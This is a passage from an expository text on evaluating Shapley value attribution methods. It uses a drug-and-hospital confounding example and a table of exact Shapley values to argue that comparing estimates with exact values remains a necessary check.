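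To see what this game measures, suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of survival by 10 points. Without the drug, patients have an 80% chance in the early stage of the disease and a 40% chance in the advanced stage, and half the patients are in each stage. Patients attend one of two equally large hospitals at random. The first treats 10% of early and 70% of advanced cases, and the second treats 30% and 90%. Overall, 58% of treated patients survive, compared with 72% of untreated patients. The drug appears to lower survival by 14 points but actually raises it by 10, so the bias is −24 points.

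The hospital affects survival only through treatment, so stage is the only confounder. The next table gives exact Shapley values, in percentage points, for four games. The first three use independent replacement and explain an advanced-stage patient at the second hospital.

| What the game divides | Stage | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Her chance of receiving the drug | +30 | +10 |
| Her chance of survival if untreated | −20 | 0 |
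| The benefit she gets from the drug | 0 | 0 |
| The bias in the overall comparison | −24.5 | +0.5 |

Only the last game measures confounding. Brockschmidt and colleagues point out that dividing the benefit of the drug gives the confounder no credit, because the benefit is the same at every stage. Dividing the chance of receiving the drug gives credit to the hospital, which isn't a confounder. An estimator could reproduce any of these rows perfectly, so a researcher can't use agreement with exact values to choose between the games.

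The last row also shows a limit of using causal roles as a benchmark. Comparing patients within each hospital, without considering their stage, increases the size of the bias from 24 to 25 points, and half of this 1-point difference goes to the hospital. A benchmark that set the hospital's correct value at exactly 0, as its causal role might suggest, would count the exact Shapley value as an error, so known roles are better for checking which variables rank highest than for checking the amounts.

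Tests on a task come closest to measuring what users need. Bilodeau and colleagues measured how well attributions predict a model's response to changes. Wang and colleagues checked whether low data values identify wrong labels, and Tang and colleagues checked whether replacing highly ranked actions lowers the risk of a crash. Such tests can show that even exact Shapley values are unhelpful, but their results are specific to the task. A method that finds wrong labels may be useless for dividing payments among data owners, because finding wrong labels requires only that the worst examples rank near the bottom.

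### Why accurate approximation still matters

Approximation errors still matter despite these objections. If data owners have agreed to share revenue by Shapley value for a stated value function, they will receive the wrong amounts if the estimates are inaccurate. A company that uses conditional values to look for proxies needs those values to be accurate. In both cases, comparing the estimates with exact values on small problems is a necessary engineering check, provided that the exact values are computed with the value function the users have chosen.

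The check also helps locate the cause of a failure. Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP values for tabular data from 500 sampled coalitions and 100 background examples, so approximation error may account for some of the poor results. Their theorem gives reason to expect that exact values would do no better, but a direct comparison would have been practical because most of the tabular datasets had only about ten features. Marques-Silva and Huang report that, in their experiments, the output of the SHAP software had little or no correlation with exact Shapley values. If so, fixing the approximation would solve only one of two problems for the software's users, because exact values would still put the switch at the top of the alarm's ranking.

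A method that isn't meant to estimate Shapley values needn't agree with them. Gradients can differ greatly from Shapley values when a model's response is curved, and they predicted the effects of small changes better than SHAP in some of the tests. Rejecting gradients for a low correlation would be a mistake if the user cares about small changes.

For methods that aim at Shapley values, a task test cannot replace comparison with the exact values. In a planted-feature test with one relevant feature among twenty, an estimator that halves every Shapley value would still rank that feature first and pass. Measuring the size of its errors against the exact values would reveal the problem.
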